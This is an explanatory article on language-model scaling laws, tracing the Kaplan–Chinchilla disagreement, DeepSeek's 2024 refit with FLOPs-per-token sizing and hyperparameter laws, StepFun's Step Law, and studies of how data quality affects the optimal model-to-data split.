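# How DeepSeek and other Chinese labs refit the scaling laws for language models

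## What a scaling law predicts, and why the first two disagreed

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the compute used to train it. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. Size is the number of parameters, N, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The amount of text, D, is the number of tokens used in training. Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run.

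Labs rely on these formulas because they can rarely afford to train a very large model twice. A team trains many small models, fits a curve to their losses, and uses it to choose the size and amount of data for the large run. The same fit also forecasts the large model's loss, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). The method's weakness is that the curve has to be extrapolated far beyond the small models. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 13 had trained any model above two billion parameters.

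In January 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek fitted its own scaling law. It had two well-known laws to compare with, one from OpenAI and one from Google's DeepMind, but they contradicted each other.

### The formula and its algebra

The form that most researchers now use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that people usually call "Chinchilla" after the model it introduced:

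$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that remains at any scale, because text is not fully predictable and even an ideal predictor would make errors. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β are fitted, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the second and third terms shrink as the model and the training text grow.

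Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted DeepMind's data and got E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With these values, the formula gives it a model penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, for a loss of about 2.000. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of about 1.974. The formula predicts a higher loss for Gopher because it was trained on too little data for its size.

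To find the best split in general, one needs the price of a run. Each token costs about six operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition on the way forward, and about twice that on the way back, when training works out how to adjust the parameters. Hence C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

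The left side measures what a one per cent larger model would gain, the right side what one per cent more data would gain. At the best split the two are equal, since otherwise moving compute from one to the other would lower the loss. For Chinchilla they nearly are. For Gopher the data side is almost three times the model side. Solving for N and D yields two power laws:

$$N_{opt} \propto C^{a},\quad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad\qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{b},\quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

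These allocation exponents sum to 1 because N times D has to grow in proportion to C. The exponent for model size has β, the data exponent, in its numerator. If the penalty for limited data falls quickly as text is added, a growing budget needs proportionally less extra text, and the larger share goes to model size. When α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every budget.

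The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the coefficients A and B. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes both α and β to be one third, in which case the best ratio is the cube of the ratio of the two coefficients. So two labs can agree on the exponents and still arrive at quite different numbers of tokens per parameter.

### Two published answers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI gave the first answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. A lab with more compute should therefore put most of it into a bigger model and stop training well before the loss levels off. The field largely did so. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and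 Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the split in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute, which gave a = 0.50. They fitted the formula above directly, which gave 0.46. The remaining method, the IsoFLOP fit, has become standard. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each, choosing the number of tokens so that every run in a group used the same compute. The losses in each group form a valley when plotted against model size. They fitted a parabola to find the bottom of each valley, and a straight line through the nine bottoms, on logarithmic axes, gave an exponent of 0.49. By all three estimates, model size and data should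 grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases. The training curves and the IsoFLOP fit also pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, which became the Chinchilla rule of thumb.

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 has a large effect as compute grows. Suppose the best model at some budget has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as much data, while Chinchilla's rule increases both about 3.2 times. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives 155 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter, while Chinchilla's gives 32 billion parameters and 630 billion tokens.

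DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla, the smaller model, did better on almost every test, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. The comparison was not fully controlled, since Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text. It also covered only one pair of models, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had no tests at intermediate scales.

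The Chinchilla optimum is the combination of model size and training data that gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model, so a lab that expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### What caused the disagreement

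Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedule, a plausible explanation that turned out to be a minor factor. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training, and labs usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through looked worse than one whose schedule had ended there.

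Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, which is that Kaplan's team did not count the embedding parameters, the table that turns each vocabulary item into a list of numbers. This table is about 5% of a model with a billion parameters, but half of a model with ten million parameters outside the table. Leaving it out therefore makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does. To check this, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Chinchilla's formula, over Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted the parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

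Porian, Wortsman and colleagues investigated the disagreement experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), with over 900 training runs on two datasets. They rebuilt Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it one step at a time. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, before the OpenAI team adjusted it for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its weights.

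| Set-up | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up rebuilt | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a prediction over the whole vocabulary. Ignoring it understates the compute of the largest models in the study by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. Kaplan's team gave every model the same 3,000 steps of warm-up, the opening stretch of a run in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. This took about 1.6 billion tokens, which for the smallest models was as long as the whole run should have been. Those models needed extra text to get through the warm-up, so the best amount of data was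 too high at low compute budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets rose. Batch size caused a similar problem, because at half a million tokens per step the small models got only a few hundred steps.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, while in Porian's sequence counting accounts for somewhat under half of the fall, and warm-up and tuning for most of the rest. The two explanations differ partly because they start from different versions of Kaplan's result. They agree that the errors were in the small runs and that learning-rate decay was not the main cause. Porian's team also got almost the same sequence on both datasets, which makes it hard to attribute the original disagreement to the choice of text.

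### How well Chinchilla has held up

The main result has survived, though one of the three estimates behind it was faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and repeated the direct fit. They found that DeepMind's constants did not match the data. The constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print added to the error. The early stop also explains why the published error bars were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives a = 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

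In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model dimensions listed beside them. Three interpretations of the counts all give about 20 tokens per parameter. The team then deliberately altered the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the ratio but keeps it constant across compute budgets, whereas adding a fixed number to every count makes the ratio change as compute grows. Omitting the embedding table is roughly the second kind of error, which fits the explanation of what went wrong in 2020. Both checks reuse DeepMind's original runs, however. Independent support comes from work like Porian's, which reached the same exponent with new models and other data.

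The IsoFLOP method, which DeepSeek and Meta have both used, also has a flaw. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the valley is not a true parabola, so the fitted minimum is slightly off unless α equals β, which makes the valley symmetric. On noise-free data from Chinchilla's published formula, the error was at most a few per cent and the exponent was exactly right. The error can be larger in real experiments, especially when the model sizes are not centred on the valley. On Meta's Llama 3 data, the parabolas gave an optimal number of tokens about 60% higher than the direct fit did, an error equivalent to 6.5% of the compute for Meta's largest model.

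A more basic objection is that the formula adds the two penalties, and so assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it did depend on model size across the whole range they examined. They fitted the Chinchilla form to their own smaller runs and used it to predict the loss of three larger ones. Its predictions were off by 5.2% on average, compared with 0.7% for a version with one extra exponent. On a loss near 2, an error of 5% is about 0.1, four times the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla calculated above. On a second set of runs, though, the two forms did about equally well at the largest scale (2.5% against 2.3%), so it is still unclear how large the problem is.

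### Data, architecture and budget

A scaling law that fits its own training runs well may still predict poorly for other data, another architecture, or compute budgets beyond those in the fit. A new lab usually changes all three at once, so if its results don't match a published law, it can't tell from the mismatch alone which change was responsible.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP fit on C4, a collection of web text, and on computer code from GitHub. Both times, the best model size and amount of data again grew about equally with compute. Neither test examined whether the quality of the text mattered, a question DeepSeek later raised. The formula also assumes that every token is new to the model, so the fit does not cover training runs that repeat text because a lab has run short of it.

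A change of architecture can greatly change the best ratio of tokens to parameters while leaving the exponent roughly the same. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) covers networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses. In its main fit, model size grows as $C^{0.556}$, which is close to Chinchilla's exponent, but the best ratio is between 3.5 and 4.9 tokens per parameter. A lab that applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to such a model would make it much too small.

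Extrapolation to larger budgets is the hardest to check, because checking it requires doing the expensive training run. Kaplan and colleagues saw that their own trends would eventually contradict each other, because the predicted loss would fall below what so little data could support. They estimated that this would happen at around $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and called that many orders of magnitude away. Gopher's training run later used $5.8 \times 10^{23}$, which is within that range. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size curve below a straight line at their highest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating it for large models. Li and colleagues found no consensus among the papers they surveyed on how many orders of magnitude a lab can safely project.

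## How DeepSeek refit the law in 2024

In January 2024 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek LLM*, a paper by Bi and colleagues that introduced two language models, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. Both were trained on two trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, according to Mohanty's *The DeepSeek Series* (2025). The paper also presented DeepSeek's own scaling law. The team kept DeepMind's IsoFLOP method, but they fitted separate laws for the batch size and the learning rate, and they measured a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations it performs on each token instead of by its parameters.

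### Laws for batch size and learning rate

The best batch size and learning rate change with scale, and Porian's experiments later showed how far bad settings in the small runs can bend a fitted curve. DeepSeek fitted one power law for each setting, with compute as the only input. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey whose later versions cover the DeepSeek paper, gives them as

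$$B_{opt} = 0.2920\,C^{0.3271} \qquad\qquad \eta_{opt} = 0.3118\,C^{-0.1250}$$

where B is the batch size in tokens and η is the learning rate. Ten times the compute multiplies the batch by 2.1 and cuts the learning rate by a quarter. A run of $10^{20}$ operations gets a batch of about one million tokens and a learning rate of 0.0010. A run of $10^{24}$ gets 21 million tokens and 0.00031.

Using compute alone keeps the laws simple, but it gives a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens the same settings as a model with five billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) objects that this hides cases such as a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text.

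### Size as operations per token

DeepSeek called its measure of size non-embedding FLOPs per token, or M. The compute of a run is then simply C = M·D, with no factor of six. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, write out M beside the two older measures, for a standard network with n layers of width d, a vocabulary of v items and training passages of l tokens:

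$$6P = 72nd^2 \qquad 6N = 72nd^2 + 6vd \qquad M = 72nd^2 + 12ndl$$

P is Kaplan's parameter count, which excludes the vocabulary table, and N is Chinchilla's, which includes it. The last term of M is the arithmetic for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the passage. These comparisons have no parameters of their own, so a parameter count doesn't include them.

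Two examples show the effect, both assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 and passages of 4,096 tokens. The figures are in billions of operations per token.

| Model | 6P | 6N | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, width 512 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 80 layers, width 8,192 | 387 | 391 | 419 |

For the large model, the three measures agree to within 8%. For the small one, 6P is less than half of M, while 6N is 30% above M because of the vocabulary table. Fitting a curve to 6N therefore overstates the compute of small models and slightly understates that of large ones. The error is modest at the scale of a working model. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counts every operation for Meta's Llama 2 7B and gets 1.12 times the 6ND figure.

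But M, like Kaplan's count, leaves out the arithmetic of the last layer. In the small example, that layer takes about 0.31 billion operations per token, nearly as many as M includes in total.

DeepSeek reported that M gave better extrapolations than either parameter count. There is little outside evidence for this. Ferbach and colleagues fitted loss against compute for their own runs, measuring compute in all three ways. M and 6P fitted about equally well, and 6N fitted somewhat worse. The exponent by which loss falls ranged from 0.065 with 6P to 0.074 with 6N. In the survey *(Mis)Fitting*, Li and colleagues refitted two collections of runs and saw no visible change when they replaced an exact count of compute with 6ND. Leaving the vocabulary table out of the model's size changed the result on one collection, and the change was larger at larger scales.

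### Eighty runs and two formulas

The main fit used eight compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, with about ten splits between model and data at each. DeepSeek scored each run in bits per byte on held-out text, which is the loss per byte instead of per token. The lowest points of the eight IsoFLOP valleys gave

$$M_{opt} = 0.1715\,C^{0.5243} \qquad\qquad D_{opt} = 5.8316\,C^{0.4757}$$

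The exponents sum to 1 and the coefficients multiply to 1, as C = M·D requires, so the two formulas describe a single fitted line with one slope and one intercept.

The exponent of 0.524 is close to Chinchilla's 0.5 and far from Kaplan's 0.73, so DeepSeek confirmed Chinchilla's main result with different data and a different measure of model size. It isn't clear that the remaining difference from Chinchilla means anything. Ferbach and colleagues point to Gemstones, another recent set of runs, where the exponent ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on how the researchers did the fit. DeepSeek also got different exponents on three datasets, which it attributed to data quality.

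Leaving the vocabulary table out of the count could also explain some of the excess over 0.5. The distortion that Pearce and Song traced to this omission appears below about 200 million parameters. DeepSeek's formula puts the best model below that size for budgets under about $6 \times 10^{18}$, which make up roughly half of the fitted range on a logarithmic scale. The attention term in M also matters most for small models but has the opposite effect, so the net effect is hard to guess.

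Outsiders can't settle this by repeating the fit because, according to Li and colleagues' survey, DeepSeek did not specify its curve-fitting method and released neither the analysis code nor the scores of the individual runs. Ferbach and colleagues digitised one DeepSeek chart, the curve of loss against compute, and found that loss falls as $C^{-0.048}$, or about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. Nearly every other study they list has an exponent close to $-0.05$ when fitted the same way. On this evidence, DeepSeek's models of early 2024 improved with compute at the usual rate.

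### From the formula to the 67B model

Dividing M by six gives a parameter count that is slightly too high, because it ignores attention. The middle two rows of the table below show the compute budgets of the models DeepSeek went on to train, calculated as 6ND.

| Compute | DeepSeek's formula | Tokens per parameter | Rule of 20 tokens per parameter | What DeepSeek trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 0.9B on 19B tokens | 22 | 0.9B on 18B | |
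| $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 30B on 470B | 16 | 26B on 530B | 7B on 2T |
| $8.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 98B on 1.4T | 14 | 82B on 1.6T | 67B on 2T |
| $10^{24}$ | 110B on 1.5T | 14 | 91B on 1.8T | |

At $10^{20}$ FLOPs, inside the fitted range, the formula and the Chinchilla rule give nearly the same result. They diverge at larger budgets because the formula's two exponents are not quite equal. The number of tokens per parameter changes as $C^{0.4757-0.5243}$, so it falls by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, from 22 at $10^{20}$ to 14 at $10^{24}$. The ratio is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If the true exponent for model size were lower by 0.01, the ratio at the 67B model's budget would be about 17% higher, counting the error only from the top of the fitted range.

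Neither of DeepSeek's models follows DeepSeek's own formula. The 67B model has about 30 tokens per parameter, twice the formula's figure, and the 7B model has nearly 290. Labs usually train past the optimum to get a model that is cheaper to run, and for the 67B model this raised the loss very little. Chinchilla's corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.966 both for 67 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and for the split DeepSeek's formula recommends, 98 billion on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla's formula was fitted to other data, so it is only a rough guide here. For the 7B model, it gives a loss 0.026 higher than at the recommended split, about the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

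DeepSeek checked its laws by extrapolating them to these two models. The 67B run used about 2,700 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, a much longer extrapolation than most published laws have been tested on. Romanyukov and colleagues describe the laws for batch size and learning rate as validated at both sizes. A successful forecast is good evidence that the loss curve stayed smooth, but weak evidence for the split between model size and data. With only one model per budget, DeepSeek couldn't tell whether a different split of the same compute would have done worse.

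### Step Law

The largest test of DeepSeek's laws for training settings came from another Chinese company, StepFun. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours on H800 chips and about 100 trillion tokens. For each of 18 combinations of model size and data they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and looked for the lowest loss. The models had between 60 million and one billion parameters, and the data ran from 2 to 100 billion tokens. The resulting formulas, which the team named Step Law, are

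$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307} \qquad\qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

Here N excludes the vocabulary table. The learning rate falls with model size and rises with the amount of data, while the batch size depends only on the amount of data. At the two compute-optimal points above, the two sets of laws compare as follows.

| | $10^{20}$ operations | $10^{24}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, DeepSeek | 0.0010 | 0.00031 |
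| Learning rate, Step Law | 0.0011 | 0.00013 |
| Batch size, DeepSeek | 1.0 million tokens | 21 million tokens |
| Batch size, Step Law | 0.4 million tokens | 5.2 million tokens |

The learning rates nearly agree at the smaller budget and differ by a factor of about 2.4 at the larger one. The batch sizes differ by a factor of 2.4 at the smaller budget and 4 at the larger. Along DeepSeek's optimal path, Step Law's learning rate falls as $C^{-0.23}$, almost twice as steeply as DeepSeek's, so the gap widens as compute grows.

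StepFun's team trained 120 versions of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, a combination it had left out of the fit. The settings from Step Law gave a loss 0.09% above the best of the 120, while those from DeepSeek's laws gave a loss 0.93% above it. If loss falls as $C^{-0.048}$, the 0.93% gap is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the run's compute.

The test was hard for DeepSeek's laws because, at 100 tokens per parameter, it lies far from the compute-optimal path, and laws that take only compute as input cannot adjust for that. Li and colleagues at StepFun criticize the laws on the same point, saying that the fixed budget narrowed the range of models and data DeepSeek could sample. The StepFun team also used a different training schedule. They lowered the learning rate to the same very small value at the end of every run, whereas the usual practice is to stop at a tenth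 of the peak. Their own comparison showed that the usual practice shifts the best peak learning rate downwards, so some of the disagreement comes from the schedule.

Nobody has shown whether DeepSeek's or StepFun's law is right at $10^{24}$ operations. A model trained at that scale would be over a hundred times larger than any in StepFun's grid, while DeepSeek has at least used its laws to train a model with 67 billion parameters. Choosing the wrong law may raise the loss only slightly, since StepFun found a broad plateau of nearly equal losses around each optimum.

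StepFun's experiments also bear on the choice of M. The team trained one group of models with the same N but different shapes, and another with the same M. The best settings and losses varied a little less in the first group, and the team took this as a sign that N is the better guide to training settings. But in the group with constant N, M ranged only from 2.8 to 3.3 billion, and every model trained on 8 billion tokens. These conditions are too narrow to show much about which measure works better across a thousandfold change in scale.

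### Later attempts to pin the settings down

Four studies in 2026 took up these laws, and between them they support the power-law form much better than any particular set of coefficients.

Romanyukov and colleagues trained models smaller than StepFun's, with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, in 935 runs on a collection of simple children's stories. Power laws still described the best settings, and the best batch size again did not depend on model size. But Step Law's learning rate was about four times the best value, and the best batch size grew as $D^{0.93}$ instead of $D^{0.57}$. The team also changed the text, vocabulary and warm-up, so model size may not be the only cause of these differences.

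In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) studied models much closer in size to StepFun's, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and still got weaker exponents for the learning rate, $N^{-0.417}D^{0.086}$. At the $10^{20}$ point, their formula gives about 0.0005, half of what both DeepSeek and StepFun recommend. They also found that batch size depends slightly on model size. When they tested the laws on the 1.7B model, which they had left out of the fit, the predicted learning rates were off by 37% on average and the batch sizes by 22%.

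Their results also help explain why DeepSeek's best learning rate falls as the compute budget grows, while StepFun's rises with the amount of data. The best rate fell with more data when the batch size was held fixed, but rose slightly when both settings were tuned, because the best batch size also grew and larger batches tolerate higher rates. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026) give a further reason in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*. DeepSeek enlarged the model along with the budget, and larger models need lower rates.

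Shulgin's team took a theoretical bound on how fast training can progress and found the settings that minimise it for a model of fixed size. The best batch size then grows as $D^{1/2}$ and the best learning rate falls as $D^{-1/4}$. The learning-rate result conflicts with Step Law, and the team leaves open whether the experiments or the assumptions behind the bound are responsible. They list DeepSeek's exponents as powers of the token count, although DeepSeek fitted them to compute. Converting them along DeepSeek's optimal path gives a batch size that grows as $D^{0.69}$ and a learning rate that falls as $D^{-0.26}$. The learning-rate exponent is close to the theoretical one, but probably by accident, because the theory fixes model size and DeepSeek's models grew with the token count.

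Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reanalysed StepFun's runs. A formula that splits the data into batch size and number of steps recovered nearly the same batch law from 28% of the runs, so such studies would need far fewer runs. The original fitting method was fragile. When Schaipp left out the runs with the most data at each model size, the batch law changed from $0.47\,D^{0.584}$ to $6.29\,D^{0.468}$. At 1.5 trillion tokens, the batch sizes given by these two laws differ by a factor of nearly two.

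Settings can also cause problems that a fitted loss curve doesn't show. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (here about 3 billion of 80 billion). With the settings that Yandex's scaling laws predicted, the experts' internal signals grew out of control, and the team had to add a penalty to the training objective before it could use the predicted learning rate. StepFun had found that Step Law gave losses within 0.5% of the best on 16 mixture-of-experts configurations, but at a far smaller scale.

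## Whether better data changes the best split between model size and data

DeepSeek repeated its fit on three datasets: an early version of its in-house text, a later version, and OpenWebText2, a public collection of web pages linked to by Reddit users. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, report that the exponent for model size was lowest on the early in-house data, which was the lowest in quality, and highest on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek concluded that a lab with better data should put more of any extra compute into model size and less into additional text.

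In the Chinchilla formula, the claim means that better text raises β relative to α, so the penalty for limited text shrinks faster compared with the penalty for limited model size. DeepSeek's explanation, quoted in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024), is that good text tends to be logically clear and easier to predict after enough training.

Three exponents are weak evidence for a general rule, and the datasets differ in more than quality. For example, DeepSeek's own text mixes English and Chinese, while OpenWebText2 is mostly English. DeepSeek suggested that differences in data might help explain why the Kaplan and Chinchilla results differed. Porian's experiments offer little support for this, because they gave nearly the same exponent on OpenWebText2 as on another web collection.

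### How other labs used the claim

The Chinese company 01.AI cited DeepSeek's claim when it enlarged one of its trained Yi models by adding layers and continuing the training. But it chose the size of its largest main model so that the model would run on a consumer graphics card. According to *Yi* (2024), the company's technical report, that model has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.1 trillion tokens, or about 90 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek's formula gives about 86 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens as the best split for the same compute.

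Li and colleagues at Microsoft used the claim in reverse, to score the quality of individual documents. Their filter runs two versions of GPT-2 on each document, one with 124 million parameters and one with 774 million, and compares their perplexities. Perplexity is the loss converted into an effective number of equally likely next tokens. A document scores highly if the larger model's perplexity is much lower than the smaller one's. They reasoned that good text raises the exponent for model size, which makes the loss fall faster as models grow. The team kept the best-scoring 70% of documents from a web crawl and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of them. It averaged 51.3% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% for a model trained on randomly selected documents and 50.7% for one trained on documents chosen by an ordinary quality classifier.

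The filter's modest success only weakly supports DeepSeek's claim, because the filter's score describes how model size affects the loss on a single document when the training set is held constant, while the allocation exponent describes how the training set affects the best model size. The derivation that connects the two also assumes that the coefficient A in the Chinchilla formula is the same for all text, but A varied widely between datasets in the largest later study.

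### A larger test with filtered web text

That study is *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, by Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026). They built 23 datasets, called QualityPajama, from one web crawl. They made fourteen by filtering the crawl, such as by removing offensive pages or duplicates, and nine contain text that a language model had rewritten. They trained over 100 models on each dataset, more than 2,000 in all, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each set of runs. To compare the datasets on the same tests, they measured the loss on the original crawl and on 16 other kinds of English text.

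Filtering moved the exponent in the opposite direction from the one DeepSeek found. The rows of the table below follow the order of filtering, except for the last two, which are alternatives to each other. The first column of exponents comes from the main results. The second is calculated as β/(α+β) from a separate list of fitted values in the paper's appendix.

| Dataset | Exponent for model size, main results | Exponent for model size, appendix | E |
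|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.477 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.299 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Code and filler text also removed | 0.318 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Only highly linked pages kept | 0.336 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 0.309 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The exponent falls only with the first filter and stays roughly level with the later ones. If data quality were causing the fall, the exponent would probably fall more steadily. The two columns also differ by up to 0.07 for the same dataset, a rough indication of how much the details of the analysis can change the result. In the appendix list, a looser form of duplicate removal brings the exponent back up to 0.41, almost where it started.

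Ardalani and colleagues also report that the best number of tokens per parameter differs between datasets by a factor of up to 182. This figure is for the compute budget of Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. That budget is about 20,000 times the compute it would take to train the study's largest model (8 billion parameters) on its largest amount of filtered text (40 billion tokens). The fitted lines for the datasets have different slopes, so the gap between them grows as they are extended. With the exponents in the main results, extending them to Llama's budget widens the gap about 34-fold. At the edge of the fitted range, the datasets would therefore differ by a factor of five or six, which would still matter to a lab.

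The training settings are another weakness. Every model had the same peak learning rate and a batch of one million tokens, so a run on 100 million tokens had only 100 steps. Kaplan's small runs had a similar problem. These settings make each exponent less reliable, but they probably don't account for the differences between datasets, since they were the same for all of them.

The runs on the rewritten datasets, which went up to 200 billion tokens, gave a narrower range of exponents. The constants in the paper imply an exponent of 0.46 for ordinary web text, 0.45 for a mixture with one third rewritten text, 0.41 for a mixture with two thirds, and 0.38 for text rewritten entirely as questions and answers. The mixtures gave lower losses than either pure dataset, but their exponents lie between those of the pure datasets, so here too the exponent does not follow the ranking by quality.

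### What counts as quality

The results may conflict partly because the researchers defined quality differently. DeepSeek ranked whole datasets, while Ardalani's team compared the effects of particular filters. Pandey used a property anyone can measure, which is how much the file-compression program gzip can shrink the text.

Pandey generated datasets from artificial grammars of increasing complexity. For each dataset, he trained models of six sizes, from 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on six amounts of text, up to 100 million tokens. As the text became harder to compress, the best split shifted towards more data. His fitted constants imply an exponent for model size of 0.55 on the most compressible text and 0.20 on the least. This seems to agree with DeepSeek, whose explanation was that good text is easier to predict. But repetitive boilerplate also compresses well, and it isn't good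 data. The fits are also doubtful, because four of the five give a negative value for E, one of them −1,693, and a loss can't be negative.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, define quality as freedom from noise. They add a factor Q to the Chinchilla formula, equal to 1 for clean text and lower for corrupted text:

$$L(N,D,Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}$$

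In the formula, noise raises the penalty for limited data but does not change the exponents. If noise makes half of the tokens useless, for example, the best number of tokens per parameter roughly doubles at every compute budget. Cleaner text then favours a larger model, as DeepSeek said, but the exponent for model size stays the same. The team tested the formula by adding noise at seven levels to translation data and web text. But they assumed from the start that quality affects only the data term, so their fits cannot show whether it also changes the exponents.

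Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on redundancy in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, a study of over 400 models from the Chinese company Meituan. They found that the gains from scaling slow down when a dataset contains too much similar material or when a lab divides its compute badly between model and data. According to Subramanyam and colleagues, the study's measure groups texts into clusters and counts densely packed clusters as low quality. An apparent earlier version, *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025), has "data density" in its title where the published one has "data quality". If redundancy makes the data penalty shrink more slowly, it lowers β, and removing the redundancy would favour larger models. This follows from the Chinchilla formula, and Chen's team did not set out to measure it.

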